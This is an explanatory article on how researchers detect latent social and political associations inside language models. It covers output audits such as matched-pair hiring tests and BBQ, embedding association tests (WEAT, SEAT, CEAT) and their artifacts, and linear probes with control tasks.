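# Finding Social and Political Associations Inside Language Models: Embedding Tests, Probes and Learned Features

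## What is a latent association, and what do output tests miss?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. That writing links groups of people to traits, jobs, crimes and political positions, and the model learns many of these links. An association is a learned statistical link between a group and an attribute. It is latent when it is present in the model's internal activity but does not show in the answers people normally get.

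Developers give models a second round of training, partly to stop them from voicing prejudice, and current models get near-perfect scores on some standard bias benchmarks. Those scores don't show whether the second round removed the underlying associations or only kept them out of the answers. To find out, researchers look inside the model, mainly with three tools. An embedding association test compares how close the model's vectors for two sets of group words are to its vectors for two sets of attribute words. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite that activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Most of this work uses open-weight models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, whose internals anyone can download. The results may not hold for the strongest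 current systems, which are closed to outsiders.

### Two identical applications

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants each for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same schooling, work history and age, but one had a distinctively White name, such as Emily, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha. The models answered "yes" or "no" to giving each applicant a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, said yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment at 108 Fortune 500 firms. The 13 newer models showed either no significant gap or a gap in favor of Black names. The largest gap in favor of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

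A matched pair is two inputs that are identical except for a cue to a person's group, such as a name that suggests their race. A difference between the model's answers is good evidence that the name mattered, but the lack of one is harder to interpret. The model may never have linked the name to a race, or it may have made a link that either didn't affect the decision or affected it in two ways that cancelled out.

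To separate these cases, we have to follow the model's computation. A model passes its input through a stack of layers and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each layer and word position. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Because the model processes text from left to right, the activations for Emily's and Lakisha's applications are the same before the name and can differ at the name and every position after it.

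A direction is a vector in this space along which some property varies. One simple way to find a candidate for race is to average the activations over many applications with Black names, do the same for White names, and subtract. An auditor might then ask whether the race direction points the same way as a direction for, say, "unqualified". The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which runs from -1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for identical ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so even a modest value can look striking. (Real activations are not spread evenly through the space, which makes chance overlaps larger than this.)

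Two interventions, ablation and steering, change the model's behavior, which the methods described so far do not. In ablation, the auditor removes a direction from the activations. If h is the activation and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the model continues from h − (h · v)v. In steering, the auditor adds the direction, and the model continues from h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) applied ablation to hiring. It used a simple synthetic dataset to find race and gender directions, then neutralized them while the model judged job candidates. Gaps in interview rates fell to under 1% in most settings and below 2.5% in all of them.

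### What the common output tests measure

An output test looks only at a model's answers. Matched-pair decisions like the one above are the most direct type, because they measure something close to the harm people worry about, but their results also depend on how the test is designed. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models, and none of 36 planned comparisons between groups survived correction for multiple testing. When the models ranked candidates whose files differed only in the name, they declared a tie every time. They also did so when the files differed only in a hobby, so the ties are weak evidence about race. When asked an open-ended question about the purpose of such a request, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Being listed first raised a candidate's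 rank by 0.11 positions, about as much as the largest group effect in the same rankings or somewhat more.

A second type of output test uses ambiguous questions. The best-known set is *BBQ*, the Bias Benchmark for QA (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which has 58,492 items in nine categories such as age, religion and disability. In one item, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A companion item adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer becomes the 22-year-old. This tests whether a stereotype overrides the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions and 89.9% of the others correctly. It was marginally more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when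 naming the right person would have confirmed a stereotype, so its remaining errors lean slightly away from stereotypes.

CrowS-Pairs (2020) consists of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence the higher probability. It is only loosely an output test, because it needs the model's probabilities and not just its finished text. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) groups such scores with the methods that need access to the model itself, which many commercial systems do not give.

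To measure a model's political leaning, researchers ask it to agree or disagree with a list of statements and place its answers on a left-right scale. If the model declines to take sides, they have little to score. Anthropic instead uses 1,350 pairs of opposed requests on 150 topics, and has another copy of Claude grade whether both sides of a pair got an equally thorough response. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on this test.

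### Asking differently

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that a model can score well on bias tests and still have strong associations, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They began with GPT-4, which picked "not enough info" on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. They then built two tests. The first was adapted from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how fast people sort words into paired categories. They used more than 33,000 prompts, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, to test eight models: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, and four open models of the Llama family.

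In the first test the model gets a shuffled list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and has to write one label after each word. Call the labels a and b, and the word sets that stereotype links to them A and B. With N(a, A) for the number of words from A that received label a, the score is

N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

and it runs from -1 to 1, with 0 for no lean. In one run GPT-4 gave "girl" to five humanities words and two science words, and "boy" to five science words and two humanities words, which makes 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another it gave "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, the maximum of 1. Across the eight models Bai and colleagues found the stereotyped lean on 19 of the 21 topics.

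In the second test, the model chooses between two people, a design based on the finding from psychology that comparing two candidates reveals implicit bias better than judging each one separately. GPT-4 writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then recommends which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. Stereotyped choices again appeared on 19 of 21 topics, though more weakly. When the same researchers asked about one person at a time instead, much of the effect disappeared. GPT-4 said yes to a female student studying science 91% of the time.

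When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, its word pairings predicted its choices. Each additional point on the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. There is reason not to rely heavily on this figure, because the decision tasks mirror the word lists and GPT-4's own pairings were in its context when it produced the decision.

Both tests examine only the model's outputs, as Bai and colleagues point out, and the researchers had no access to GPT-4's internals. For comparison, they computed embedding scores from separate OpenAI embedding models, which correlated only moderately with the word scores (r = 0.36 across prompts). The study does show that an indirect question can bring out associations that a direct one hides. But the indirect question has its own bias, because the instruction to label every word doesn't allow "neither" as an answer.

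A model's word score can also change when it reasons before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, reran 15 of the topics with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.589 to 0.181. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.130, compared with 0.413 for GPT-4.1, although they are different models. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed.

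Open-ended writing is another indirect test, and a more natural one. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the models filled in at least twice as often as usual. Human raters then judged which of these links reinforce harmful stereotypes. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful links, including models that score almost perfectly on BBQ. In 10 of the 23 models, for instance, wealthy characters were disproportionately Jewish, a pattern that can be seen only by comparing many stories.

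### Encoded, potent, in use

An auditor who finds race in the activations for Lakisha's application can make three claims of rising strength, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the association is encoded, meaning that someone can read it from the activations. A probe would support this claim if it predicted the attribute on new inputs clearly better than a probe trained the same way on shuffled labels. But activations also contain a lot of information that doesn't influence a given answer. For example, a probe could probably recover the number of letters in Lakisha's name, but that wouldn't show that the model uses name length in hiring decisions.

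A stronger claim is that the association is potent, meaning that pushing on it changes the model's outputs. The evidence is an intervention, such as steering the model along the race direction and finding that the rate of "yes" answers changes, while equally large pushes along random directions have no effect on it. This doesn't show that the association affects outputs in ordinary use, because the push may be several times larger than any difference a real name produces, and a strong enough push can make a model do many things it would never otherwise do.

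The association is in use if it shapes outputs in ordinary operation. To test this, the auditor has to use realistic inputs and differences of natural size. One way is to run Lakisha's application, replace only the component along the race direction with its value from Emily's run, and count how many decisions flip across thousands of such pairs. If this closes an existing gap in decisions and leaves unrelated answers unchanged, it is good evidence that the association is in use.

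People can also know a stereotype without acting on it. A math teacher can know the stereotype that girls are bad at math, and recite it if asked, without marking girls down. If a colleague brought it up before every grading session, the marks might start to shift. That would show that the stereotype can affect this teacher's grading, but not that it affected last term's grades.

There is some direct evidence that a strong association in a current model need not affect its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which mark membership of the elite. For each surname, the models spread 100 probability points over levels of school and university prestige. Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more points on high status for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its scores for matched applicants differed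 by a hundredth of a point. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was too small to matter by a standard fixed in advance. Across all eight, the strength of the association was only weakly correlated with the effect on decisions (r = 0.201, with a very wide margin of error at this sample size). When the prompt allowed the models to say that a surname was not enough evidence, four of them always did so. Abdullah X measured both the associations and the decisions from outputs, so the study cannot show where in the model the association stops affecting the decision.

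### Is it worth looking inside?

Those who think output tests miss latent associations point first to the narrow range of inputs that any set of prompts covers. A 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues that fine-tuning changes a model's responses only for a certain range of inputs, and that the trained preferences largely disappear outside it. Adding realistic details to hiring prompts can bring gaps back. Output tests also can't show what a model would have chosen when it refuses to answer. In Bai and colleagues' decision tests, the models refused about 20% of the time, most often on guilt and weapons. Researchers can still read the activations when a model refuses. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own data may also undo the trained restraint by accident, so it would help to know beforehand what that restraint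 was holding back.

The opposing view is that an internal score may not correspond to any harm. Parrish and colleagues warned in 2021 that bias in a model's representations does not by itself mean biased outputs. Abramski and colleagues note that internal and task-based measures often fail to correlate, and a 2021 comparison across hundreds of trained models found no reliable relation between them. A regulator who penalized models for their internal scores could therefore penalize some that treat people equally. There is also a reason to keep some of these associations. A model with no trace of the stereotype about Jews and money could not recognize an antisemitic joke that relies on it, and Bai and colleagues say for this reason that they do not necessarily want a model that scores zero.

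## What do embedding association tests measure?

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the original embedding association test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They built it for models that store one fixed vector per word. Current language models compute a new activation for a word in every sentence, and this difference causes much of the trouble with later versions of the test.

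### From reaction times to vectors

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task that Bai and colleagues also adapted. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues published the task in 1998. In one round, participants give one response to flowers and pleasant words and another to insects and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairing switches. Most people are much faster when flowers go with pleasant words, which psychologists take as a sign of a link in memory. With 32 participants, the average times (on a log scale) differed by 1.35 standard deviations, an effect size above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. Psychologists still disagree about how well the test measures a person's bias.

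Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with cosine similarity. Their vectors came from GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a single vector of 300 numbers. A word's vector depends on which words appear near it in 840 billion words of web text, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

The test needs four lists. X and Y hold the target words, such as White and Black names, and A and B hold the attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Each target word w gets a score:

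s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive score means that w lies closer to A than to B. The effect size d compares the scores of the two target lists:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The researchers calculate the p-value with a permutation test. They pool X and Y, split the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and find the share of splits that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. If the groups didn't differ, the real difference would usually be similar to those from the other splits.

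### A worked example

Suppose that, with pleasant words as A and unpleasant words as B, Emily scores 0.02 and Greg 0.03, while Lakisha scores 0.00 and Jamal 0.01. The mean is 0.025 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second, a difference of 0.02. The four scores have a sample standard deviation of about 0.013, so d is about 1.5, nearly twice the threshold for a large effect. But the difference of 0.02 is smaller than the noise in a single cosine, since two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero.

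If every score were ten times larger, the difference would grow to 0.2, but the standard deviation would also grow tenfold, so d would stay at 1.5. d therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, not the absolute size of the gap. A debiasing method that shrank every score to a tenth of its value would leave d unchanged. With only one word per list, d is always at its maximum or minimum possible value, unless the two scores are equal.

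The difference in the example is not statistically significant. Four words can be split into an X pair and a Y pair in only six ways. The real split has the largest difference of the six, so its one-sided p-value is 1/6, the smallest possible. With three words a side the minimum is 1/20, and with eight it is 1/12,870. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues point out in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) that a large effect size does not guarantee a more significant result.

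The high d shows only that Emily and Greg lean further toward the pleasant words than the other pair does. None of the four scores is negative, so neither pair leans toward the unpleasant words. This also happens with real lists. In the test of young and old people's names, both sets of names are closer to the pleasant words, and d is still 1.21.

### What WEAT found

Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every stereotype they tested. Two of the tests below have no human counterpart and use names from a field experiment on résumés. The p-values are upper bounds.

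| Target words | Attribute words | Words per target list | d in people | d in GloVe | p in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ |
| White / Black names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| White / Black names (résumé study) | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 | – | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
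| White / Black names (résumé study) | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | 16 | – | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Math / arts | Male / female words | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
| Science / arts | Male / female words | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² |

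The career and family row doesn't show that GloVe is more sexist than people are, because the human d describes variation among people, while the d in GloVe describes variation among words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), likens the GloVe score to an average over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to see how those writers differed. It also gives the maximum of d as 2.0. There is a maximum because the standard deviation covers both lists together, so it grows with the gap between them. A score of 1.81 means that the male and female names barely overlap in their associations.

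The table also shows that the p-value depends on the length of the lists. The flower and insect test has the same d as the test with the first set of résumé names, 1.50, but with 25 words a side instead of 16, its p-value is about a thousand times smaller.

Some of the associations the method detects are accurate. In a related test on 50 occupations, the closeness of each job word to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in US labor statistics. Most nurses are women, so a model that didn't associate nurses with women would be missing a fact. An association score can't separate such facts from prejudice.

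### From words to sentences

By 2019 researchers were moving from GloVe to models that process whole sentences, in which "Lakisha" had no single vector. The simplest way to keep using WEAT was to put each word into a short sentence that added as little meaning as possible, then compare the sentences' vectors. May, Wang and colleagues' *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019) introduced this method as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). *IndiBias* (2024), a set of bias tests for India, uses templates such as "[Anjali] is here" and "This is a [caring]".

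SEAT also needs a rule for turning many activations into one vector. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (Tan and Celis, 2019) lists the usual options: averaging over all positions, or taking the activation at the first or last one. Tan and Celis ran 92 association tests, some on sentence vectors and some on the vector of the tested word within the sentence. Among the tests about combined identities, the share with a significant positive effect ranged from 10% to 71% depending on the model.

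SEAT assumes that the template is neutral, that the chosen vector represents the inserted word, and that cosine similarity is a sensible measure of how alike sentences are. May and colleagues had doubts about both the templates and the cosines. Their results were oddly sensitive to the particular words and sentences used, and they suggested that the templates might carry more meaning than they had expected. "This is a caring", for example, is ungrammatical, which may well affect the vector a model produces. They warned that the findings might not generalize beyond their own test items. The newer models they tested looked less biased than the older ones, which could mean that the models had improved or that the test had stopped working.

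The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from Guo and Caliskan's *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2021), uses real sentences from Reddit instead of templates. It takes each word's vector from a sentence containing that word and computes an effect size from these vectors. It repeats this many times with new sentences and pools the effect sizes with a random-effects model, a statistical method for combining studies whose true effects may differ. The distribution of effect sizes shows how much the association depends on context.

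CEAT assumes that the sampled sentences represent how people normally use the word, and that a pooled average is meaningful even if the effect is strong in some contexts and reversed in others. The rest of each sentence also affects the word's vector. If Reddit users mostly wrote "Lakisha" in jokes about names, its vector would partly reflect the jokes, and the score would mix what the model has learned about the name with what those users wrote around it.

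Applying either test to a model like Llama-3.1-8B requires choosing which of its 32 layers to use, and WEAT doesn't specify one. The auditor must also choose how to represent rare names, which often split into several pieces, each with its own activation, while common names stay whole. An auditor who tries every combination and reports the largest d is likely to find an association in almost any model.

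### Artifacts

In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and that a tester can make virtually any word appear gender-biased relative to another by choosing the right attribute words. They proposed using the relational inner product association instead, which takes the dot product of a word's vector with a gender direction. By that measure, the training method behind word2vec embeddings does not, on average, make most words more gendered than they are in its training text, but it does amplify gender in words that are gendered by stereotype or by definition.

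The choice of words can affect the result even when nobody picks them to get a particular outcome. The science list in the science and arts test has only eight entries, including "Einstein", which one would expect to lie near "he" and "his" simply because Einstein was a man. The original list of 25 unpleasant words contains "jail", "prison" and "poverty", so part of the racial result could come from news coverage of crime and hardship. The shorter list (words like "nasty", "awful" and "failure") leaves those three out. With it, the effect for the résumé names falls from 1.50 to 1.28, so the three words cannot account for most of the effect.

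The permutation test does not protect against a bad list of attributes, because it reshuffles the target words but keeps the attribute words fixed. Comparisons with neutral words would help, but *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) notes that many studies include none and that the lists are usually small. Running the same test on random attribute lists, matched to the real ones in length and word frequency, would give a better null distribution.

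Translating a word list literally can change what the test measures. An early Spanish version of WEAT used literal translations of the English words. In Spanish, nearly all the nouns on the science and arts lists are grammatically feminine (*ciencia*, *geometría*, *escultura*, *novela*), and words that share a grammatical gender have vectors that lie closer together, so the gender scores partly measured grammar. The list also kept names such as Amy, which are uncommon in Spanish-speaking communities and suggest the upper class there. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the lists in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, often using adjectives that have both a masculine and a feminine form.

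Another known problem with WEAT is its sensitivity to word frequency. A rare word's vector is noisier because it depends on few examples. Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 of the 50 Black names in the original psychology test because they were too rare in the web text, then deleted 18 White names at random to keep the lists the same length. This didn't make the remaining names equally common, and if the two lists differ in frequency, some of the gap between them may have nothing to do with race.

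The opposite error is also possible, where the score falls but the association stays. A debiasing method from 2016 finds a gender direction in the embedding and removes it from words that ought to be neutral, which is the same operation as ablation. Afterwards "nurse" has no component along that direction, but it may still be close to "receptionist" and far from "carpenter", because "nurse" and "receptionist" keep everything else they had in common. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two debiasing methods and concluded that they mostly hide the bias. The measured bias dropped substantially, but the distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, which could be recovered from those distances.

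This fits with a more favorable result from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who proved that, under certain conditions, removing the direction is equivalent to training on text that is unbiased with respect to the words that define the direction. So the method can break the link between "nurse" and "she" but leave the one between "nurse" and "receptionist" intact. The embedding would then pass a WEAT built from "he" and "she", but a program that uses it could still treat the stereotypically female jobs alike.

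### Do the scores predict behavior?

Much of the early work on debiasing assumed that a lower WEAT score would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, but knew of no research that had confirmed this assumption. They trained embeddings with word2vec and fastText, and raised or lowered the bias in them either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving chosen pairs of word vectors closer together or farther apart. They measured each altered embedding's WEAT score, used the embedding in an application, and compared the application's errors across groups.

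One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, has sentences about two workers, such as a physician and a secretary, and shows whether the system makes more mistakes when the right answer goes against the stereotype. The other application was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

WEAT scores did not reliably track the error gaps across settings. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but absent with fastText, which builds its vectors from fragments of words, so a change to one word also affects others. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with the gap in recall (the share of hateful tweets caught) was moderately positive under one method of altering the embeddings and moderately negative under the other. Spanish showed no consistent pattern either. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues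 advised researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the comparison had been unfair to WEAT. One of the lists in the earlier study, for instance, measures whether math is closer to men and the arts to women, while WinoBias tests whether a system treats physicians as men. They took the job words and pronouns from WinoBias itself, used those as the WEAT lists, and generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias. Now the correlation between WEAT and the error gap was between 0.83 and 0.91. With the old lists it was between −0.22 and 0.11. (The 2021 paper prints the word score with a maximum where Caliskan and colleagues take a mean. Since Katô and Miyao use the mean and still find nothing with the old lists, that difference can't explain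 the earlier result.)

Katô and Miyao varied the bias using an expanded version of the word lists they measured it with, so their two conditions differed in which words were altered as well as which were measured. In the matched condition, they altered and measured job words. In the unmatched condition, they altered words about math, science, the arts, careers and family, which may hardly have moved "physician" and "secretary" relative to "he" and "she". If so, there was little variation for WEAT to predict. The matched result shows that changing an association can change behavior that depends directly on it, but it is weaker evidence that the WEAT score of an unaltered embedding predicts anything. An error gap of about 0.1 remained on WinoBias even when the WEAT score was zero.

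For hate speech, matching the words didn't help much, with correlations from −0.23 to 0.33 across gender and race. Part of the reason may be that opposing effects offset each other in a combined accuracy score. A stronger link between Black-sounding words and hateful ones should make a detector flag more Black-sounding tweets, which catches more real hate speech and also produces more false alarms. But the separate scores showed no clear pattern either. Katô and Miyao's best guess is that WinoBias tests which job goes with which pronoun, much as WEAT does, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. A detector has to judge the whole tweet, so the similarity between two words has little effect on the result.

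### Probabilities in place of vectors

All of this concerns static embeddings, which current language models have replaced. The next generation included models such as BERT, which developers fine-tuned for each task. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of these models largely found that bias in the original model did not predict bias on the task after fine-tuning. People now adapt models mainly by prompting them, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the older results don't show whether the same is true of today's systems.

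Sivakumar and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Llama 3 in two sizes, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they measured the difference between how often a model picks the occupation when the sentence has a male pronoun and when it has a female one. They calculated this gap first from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as a continuation of the text, and then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. On a version of the BBQ questions, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Instruction tuning, part of the second round of training, reduced the gaps somewhat but hardly changed their pattern. For Mistral and Falcon, the scores before and after it correlated at more than 0.98.

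The correlation can be high even when the amount of bias changes. In Llama 3 70B, the average size of the gender gap fell from 22% to 10% when the model got a plain multiple-choice prompt, but the occupations with the strongest male lean beforehand still tended to have the strongest male lean afterwards. (The published table has identical figures for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with plain prompts, which looks like a copying error.) The occupations in WinoBias are also all stereotypically male or female, so two measures that pick up the stereotype at all will correlate strongly across them.

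The meaning of "intrinsic" has also changed. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used it for the geometry of vectors, while Sivakumar and colleagues use it for next-word probabilities, which are close to outputs. Their result shows that two ways of asking a model the same question agree, and they make no claim about causes.

Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, keep more of the original test. They give the model a prompt such as "These words are associated: man and", take the probability of each attribute word as the next word, and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 across the list. They then use these in WEAT's formula in place of the cosines. In GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B's chat version, all ten of the original tests showed associations in the same direction as in humans. This result is less impressive because the researchers had used the same ten tests, among other data,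 to choose the prompt's wording on GPT-2. The wording matters a lot, since switching between their two prompts changed GPT-2's correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.57 to 0.74.

They also checked the scores against behavior by having the chat model rate the pleasantness of 398 words. Its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the probability-based scores and at 0.89 with people's ratings from a 1986 study, so the human ratings were the better predictor. The study is good evidence that such a metric can track a model's attitude to words, but it offers no direct evidence about discrimination because the words were mostly ordinary vocabulary, not names of groups.

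An intervention gives a stronger test than a correlation. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to give "women" and "men" equal probabilities when asked questions such as who often has trouble repaying a loan. The gap in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then trained the original and altered models to predict income, employment and credit risk from personal data, and used three measures to compare how fairly the models treated men and women. The altered models were fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons.

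Most of the improvements were small, though. Llama's measured association fell by almost 90%, but the gap between the rates at which it predicted a high income for men and for women only went from 0.308 to 0.303. On credit risk, the same kind of gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118. In another experiment, the researchers froze each model, took its internal vectors for the same data, and trained a simple classifier on them. Most gaps shrank here too, and Gemma's difference in accuracy between men and women on the employment data roughly halved, from 0.199 to 0.104. Some of the improvement may not come from the weakened stereotype, because the fine-tuning could change any of the model's weights and the comparison was with an untouched model. A model fine-tuned for as long on something unrelated would have been a useful control.

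### How far do mismatched metrics explain the disagreement?

Mismatched words explain much of the weak correlation between embedding tests and application behavior. On WinoBias, matching the words raised the correlation from about zero to about 0.9, with the same kind of embedding and the same kind of application. The caveat about which words Katô and Miyao altered applies here, but the result still supports this explanation, since there is no reason to expect a score for math and the arts to track how an application treats physicians and secretaries. For hate speech, however, matching the words made little difference.

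The studies also differ in what they correlate. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared many versions of an embedding to see whether a weaker association goes with fairer behavior. Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within a single model to see whether those with the strongest lean before prompting also have the strongest lean after it. Both findings can be correct. Suppose two models rank forty jobs identically from most male to most female. The scores can then predict which jobs get stereotyped answers within each model, but not which model gives more stereotyped answers, because that may depend on how each developer trained its model to respond.

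An auditor choosing between models, or checking whether a fix worked, needs to compare across models, and recent evidence on that comparison is thin. Sivakumar, Hodel, Arzaghi and their colleagues all measured associations by probabilities, so their studies don't show whether the distances between activations, which WEAT, SEAT and CEAT measure, predict anything about the behavior of a model like Llama.

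## What does a successful probe show?

An embedding association test can find only links between the words on its lists. A probe learns from labeled examples, so it can pick up differences that nobody thought to list. But it can also learn something other than what the labels were meant to capture, and a high score alone doesn't show which it learned.

### Building a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Llama-3.1-8B represents the race that an applicant's name suggests. The auditor collects 1,000 applications, half with distinctively Black names and half with distinctively White ones, and runs each through the model. The auditor saves one activation from each run, such as the one from layer 15 at the last word, or the average over all positions in that layer. This gives 1,000 labeled vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The auditor sets 200 of them aside for testing and trains the probe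 on the other 800, leaving Llama's own weights unchanged.

The usual probe is a logistic regression. It has a weight vector w and an offset b, and for an activation h it gives the probability of a Black name as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the applications with Black names and close to 0 for the others, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. A simpler method sets w to the difference between the two groups' mean activations, as we did to find a candidate race direction in the hiring example. This method is less likely to overfit, but it ignores how the activations vary within each group.

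The auditor then scores the 200 held-out applications. Accuracy is the share that the probe labels correctly. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random application from one group gets a higher score than a random application from the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 90% of the names were White, a probe that always answered "White" would be 90% accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5.

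Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, used this method on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They took BBQ-style questions in four languages, with enough context to settle the answer, and appended either the correct answer or the stereotyped one. They then trained logistic regressions at each layer to distinguish the two. The probes did best in the middle layers, well before the layers estimated to influence the output most. Their peak macro-F1 scores were 0.845 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.9 in the other two models. Guessing gives about 0.5, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.494 and 0.498.

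The activations contain something that separates the two kinds of answer. But the stereotyped answer to these questions is also wrong, because the context contradicts it. A probe could score highly by detecting the contradiction, even if the model had no representation of the stereotype.

### Fitting noise

A linear probe with 4,096 weights and an offset can fit any labeling of up to 4,097 activations, unless the points line up in some special way. Our auditor has only 800 training examples, so the probe could fit them perfectly even if the labels were random. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained probes on data in which 70% of the sentences had random labels, and the AUC on the training data stayed near 1. So only the score on held-out texts counts, and only if those texts are really new. If the same names appear in the training and held-out texts, the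 probe can memorize which names belong to which group.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe memorizes. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. They also made a control task, in which each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

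A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, because it was much better at memorizing the random tags. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. The linear probes were still the most selective, which is a good reason to start with one.

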